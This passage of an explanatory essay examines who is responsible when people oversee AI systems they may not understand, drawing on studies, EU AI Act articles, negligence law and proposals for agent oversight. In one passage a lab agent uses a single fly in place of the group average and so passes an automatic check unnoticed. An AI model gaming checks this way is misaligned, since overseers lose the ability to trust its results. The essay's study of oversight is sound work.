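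The argument is plausible, but the article offers no measurements of declining skill. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when the automated system was wrong, although they had the information to notice. These pilots failed to check the system, which can happen even when a pilot's skills are intact. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that more AI assistance can backfire if workers' skill depends on how they work, but their model is also theoretical.

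Better evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time.

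The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors did the task themselves, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. Still, the result is a warning that performance without the tool can drop within months. It is conjecture that lawyers, programmers or researchers lose skill at a similar rate, or that the loss makes them worse at catching an AI's errors.

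Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, improved by more than seven points between the first and last rounds. They had kept judging sentences for themselves, many of them without help. The World Economic Forum article similarly recommends that employers require knowledge workers to practise regularly without AI, as pilots do without autopilot. Such a requirement would go further than European law's general duties to train overseers.

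Practice without the AI preserves an overseer's existing skills, but it can't prepare her for work that no person has ever been able to do, such as judging a protein design based on patterns she has no concepts for. To learn that work, she would have to practise on the system's own output and check her judgments against outcomes or planted errors. Two planted errors a day would give her about twenty chances to learn for every error the system made by itself.

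## Who is held responsible for understanding

Practice and planted errors can make an overseer better at her work, but some faulty outputs will still get past her, and the people they harm will want to know who should have noticed. In the Bun port, Sumner merged code he had not read in full. It was still reasonable to hold him responsible for it, because he had designed the checks and could have refused to merge. But many overseers have no say in how the checking works and little real power to refuse anything.

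### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build on these conditions to explain when oversight works. They argue that an effective overseer needs four things:

- Causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
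- Epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it out, which may be impossible after hours of dull monitoring.
- Fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks. A racist overseer of a university admissions system, who overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, lacks them.

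Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Controls that make no difference, which they call pseudo-options, do not count towards causal power. Their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace where others ignore whatever the overseer does.

An overseer can have epistemic access without full understanding, as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. Suppose she cannot understand a system's protein designs, but she knows that one in twenty is toxic and that a laboratory test detects the toxic ones. She then knows to test the designs, even though she doesn't know why any of them works. She lacks access only when she cannot find out where the danger is from any test, relevant track record, colleague or second system.

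If she lacks it, on this account she is not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if preventing it was part of her job. The manager who appointed her may be responsible. If he knew that nobody could check the output and deployed the system anyway, he had both control and the relevant knowledge.

Taken literally, though, the account also excuses an overseer who didn't recognise the danger because she skipped her training. Most people would blame her, because she had the chance to learn. Judging responsibility therefore requires considering earlier choices as well as what she knew when the system failed. The same applies to a company that could have tested a system before buying it and chose not to.

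### How European law divides the duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring and medicine. It divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

| Party | What the Act requires or allows | What it leaves open |
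|---|---|---|
| Provider | Must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately (Article 13), and so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | How much an overseer has to understand |
| Deployer | Must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | What to do if nobody is competent |
| Affected person | May ask the deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Whether anyone must know why the system produced its output |

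Article 14 requires the provider to enable an overseer, so far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. Sterz and colleagues find their own conditions in this list, except for fitting intentions, since the law is mainly concerned with conduct. They also find the list uneven, because it precisely requires a stop button but uses the phrase "properly understand", which could mean almost anything. The list also never mentions the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to see in order to recognise a mistake.

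A doctor who knows that a diagnostic system is unreliable for children understands one of its limitations, even if she can't explain a single diagnosis. The law's wording therefore seems to allow an overseer to rely on test results and a track record. It is less clear how such an overseer would interpret the output "correctly" when the system uses concepts she lacks. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide case by case what effective oversight means.

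None of these four articles places a duty directly on the individual overseer. She can still be held responsible under her employment contract, the rules of her profession, and the general law on negligence and crime. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

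### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology's Digest, Htin gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Htin thinks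 the driver took the blame for a flawed design, because people who monitor a mostly reliable system predictably stop paying attention.

That is a reason to blame Uber too, but the driver did not face a knowledge gap, because anyone watching the road could have recognised a pedestrian. Htin's other example is closer to the problem of overseeing a more capable system. Social workers are blamed for ignoring the data if they override a child-welfare algorithm and a tragedy follows. They are also blamed if they accept its advice and the advice is discriminatory. They may have no way of knowing which mistake they are about to make.

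AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, put ordinary users in a similar position. When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Passi and Singh (2026) dispute this in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society. They argue that users can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can direct it. In the products they studied, developers concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. In one test by other researchers, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a one-sentence question about which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Their log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

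Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents. The scientists asked one agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps.

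These scientists had designed the task and knew the correct result. A scientist using the agent for new research would have no known result to check against, and her name would be on the paper. Passi and Singh's evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, so it shows how users can miss such errors but not how often they do.

### What developers, deployers and users should each do

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the burden of oversight currently falls "almost entirely on users". Passi co-wrote both works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

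Both works recommend that developers make an agent's actions easier to examine. Passi and Singh suggest that a user should be able to click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They also want developers to explain what each control does and show only the information that suits the task. Mitchell and colleagues would add deliberate friction. An agent might have to stop for explicit verification before a consequential action, or ask the user to record her own view before showing its recommendation.

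Passi and Singh say deployers should insist on access to an agent's logs as a condition of adopting it. Deployers should also decide in advance who can halt the agent, withdraw its passwords or demand that it repeat a task, and give those people enough time and training. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them practise without AI, to counter the loss of skill. They would also bar people from giving approvals they benefit from, and abolish output targets that penalise careful review.

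Users would still examine the work and intervene. They would also have to keep up their expertise and notice when their attention was failing. Passi and Singh argue that users should not be responsible for supervising systems that were not designed to be supervised.

Some of these measures may not work well. Freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers still showed confirmation bias when they recorded a view beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring whether reviewers are spending less time on each decision or disagreeing with the agent less often. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to assess performance. An employer could also use the data to blame the reviewer after an accident.

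The proposals are most promising where people lack information or attention. A feature that linked each output to its steps would have helped the biologists find the single fly, because they already knew why averaging over all the flies mattered. It would help much less if someone could not recognise a bad step even after reading it.

### How responsible an overseer feels

Technical support can improve an overseer's decisions while leaving her less to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how having fewer options affects her sense of responsibility. They recruited 274 participants online, and each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and six actions appeared on the screen. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants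 had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all.

In the first nine situations, the correct action was always available. In the last one, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The number of actions had a large overall effect, accounting for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers (H = 98.87, p < .001). It also affected how much people felt they had caused the crash and how well they felt they understood it. It made no significant difference to how responsible they held the developer. The paper's summary also reports no significant difference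 in how responsible they held the AI system, but its results show a small effect, equivalent to about 4% of the variation (H = 11.35, p < .01).

Of the restrictions, only limiting people to one action significantly improved their decisions. The design that made the drone safest therefore also left people feeling least responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as she keeps a meaningful choice.

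The last situation complicates that conclusion. No action could have saved the drone, yet participants who had several to choose from felt more responsible for the crash. Those actions were pseudo-options, as Sterz and colleagues define the term. The appearance of a choice seems to have been enough to make people feel responsible, so a company could make overseers feel responsible without giving them real power. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices. Participants with more actions had also made more mistakes in earlier rounds, and their ratings may partly reflect the resulting crashes. Either way, an overseer's sense of responsibility is poor evidence that she had the power to prevent a failure.

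### Keeping someone answerable

If no named person is responsible for a system, the developer can blame the way people used it, the employer can blame the software, and the user can say she followed instructions. Naming someone gives the people affected a person to ask. It may also make the named person more careful, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model suggests. But Sterz and colleagues point out that the obligation to explain can make overseers less careful. An overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may let a doubtful output through if she cannot say exactly what is wrong with it.

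In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the responsible person do much of her work before the agent acts. She would write what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her.

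In one example, the leader of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. The secretary has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would miss this if she reviewed one decision at a time. When she reviews the whole week, she realises that she never wrote down how much mentoring matters to her, and she revises the agenda.

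With this method, she needs to know her own commitments and compare the agent's behaviour with them, but she need not follow its reasoning in every case. That suits overseeing a secretary, whose work she could do herself. It is less helpful if she lacks the concepts to say what the agent must avoid, or to recognise from the records that it has gone wrong. The method also takes time, and Baum and colleagues warn that writing agendas and inspecting records could become a ritual that changes nothing.

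On this view, an agent who causes a harm that her role required her to guard against is "strictly" answerable for it. She owes the people affected an account of what happened even if she did nothing wrong. This does not mean she deserves blame. She may be able to show that her agenda was right, or admit that it was inadequate but explain why she could not have known.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she has nothing to answer for if she had no opportunity to foresee the harm. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. The reply also applies to the overseer who skipped her training, since she had an opportunity to learn.

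The provider must answer too if its system failed to follow a sound agenda. Baum and colleagues argue that one party's responsibility need not reduce another's, so both may owe a full account of the same harm.

On one view, if nobody can make genuine oversight of a system possible, the responsible person should postpone using it. The duty to understand the system thus becomes a duty not to rely on it when epistemic access is impossible. A hospital might reply that patients would die if it refused to use an accurate system merely because nobody could explain it. This is a good reply where the hospital can compare the system's diagnoses with later outcomes and limit the damage from errors, but not where errors would remain hidden or do irreparable harm.

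The scheme also depends on other people distinguishing between being answerable for a system and being to blame for its failures. An employer looking for a culprit may not. Naming someone as answerable is fair only if she could have refused or changed the deployment. A manager who approved the purchase usually had that power, but a junior employee who reviews the outputs did not.

### Negligence when nobody can check

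Courts often decide whether someone took reasonable care. Htin analyses this with the American judge Learned Hand's formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

A knowledge gap can change the result of this calculation, as a hypothetical example shows. A system that looks for tumours is wrong in one case in 100, and each error causes a loss of $50,000. A doctor can spend $100 worth of time checking each result. If her check catches half of the errors, it prevents an average loss of $250 per case, so leaving it out is negligent. If the system relies on patterns that she cannot see and her check catches only one error in 100, it prevents an average loss of $5 per case, so a reasonable doctor would leave it out.

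Htin describes the same problem by saying that B approaches infinity when a clinician must verify something she cannot perceive. He concludes that the calculation then either fails or excuses her. But that conclusion applies only to checking by eye. Suppose a biopsy costs $1,000 and catches every error, but doing one in every case would prevent an average loss of only $500 per case. If the hospital can identify a group of cases in which the system is wrong 10% of the time, a biopsy in that group prevents an average loss of $5,000, and omitting it would be negligent. A court would then have to decide whether the hospital looked for such a group.

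Htin would give deployers a duty to design the human's role properly. For example, a judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a risk score, and staff would train on cases in which the system fails. Developers would have to show that people can oversee their product. If a product caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume negligence unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the system after release and report failures to a central database, and no company could then call a type of failure recorded there unforeseeable.

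The case for placing more of the burden on developers is that one improvement to a system can save thousands of users from checking the same thing separately. Htin says that building in interpretability costs far less than all that checking, but he gives no figures, and nobody yet knows how to build it into some systems. His defence based on standards also has a weakness, since a developer could complete every step of a risk management process and still sell a system that its users cannot oversee. A better test would measure how many planted errors trained users catch.

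The main alternative is strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even if the maker was not careless. Htin fears that this would discourage innovation and threaten open-source developers. The advantage of strict liability is that a court does not have to decide what anyone could have understood, which is the hardest question when the knowledge gap is wide.

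### Whether the duty can belong to the system

Participants in the drone experiment held the AI system about as responsible for the crash as its developer. Faas and colleagues note that this judgment conflicts with the dominant philosophical accounts, which reserve moral agency for beings with capacities that adult humans typically have and computers lack.

A developer can train a system to explain itself clearly and call it defective when it doesn't. In that sense a system "should" be understandable, much as a bridge should carry a certain load. If the bridge falls, people hold the engineers responsible, because only they could have recognised the obligation and can answer for failing to meet it. If a system writes an apology, that doesn't compensate anyone, and people still decide whether to correct or withdraw it.

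Future systems might have the capacities that moral agency requires. Even then, if Baum and colleagues are right that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, giving a system a duty would not reduce its maker's duty. Assigning the duty to the system alone would relieve the maker, who has the most power to change the system.

The deployer shares this duty with the maker, because it can make an understandable system impossible to oversee by switching off its logs, using it for work nobody has tested it on or giving its reviewer ten seconds per case. Makers also have gaps in their knowledge, since no developer can inspect billions of numerical settings and say what each contributes to an answer. A maker cannot reasonably owe an explanation that nobody can give, but it can still owe its customers its test results, a list of known failures and a clear statement of the uses for which it has no evidence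 of safety.
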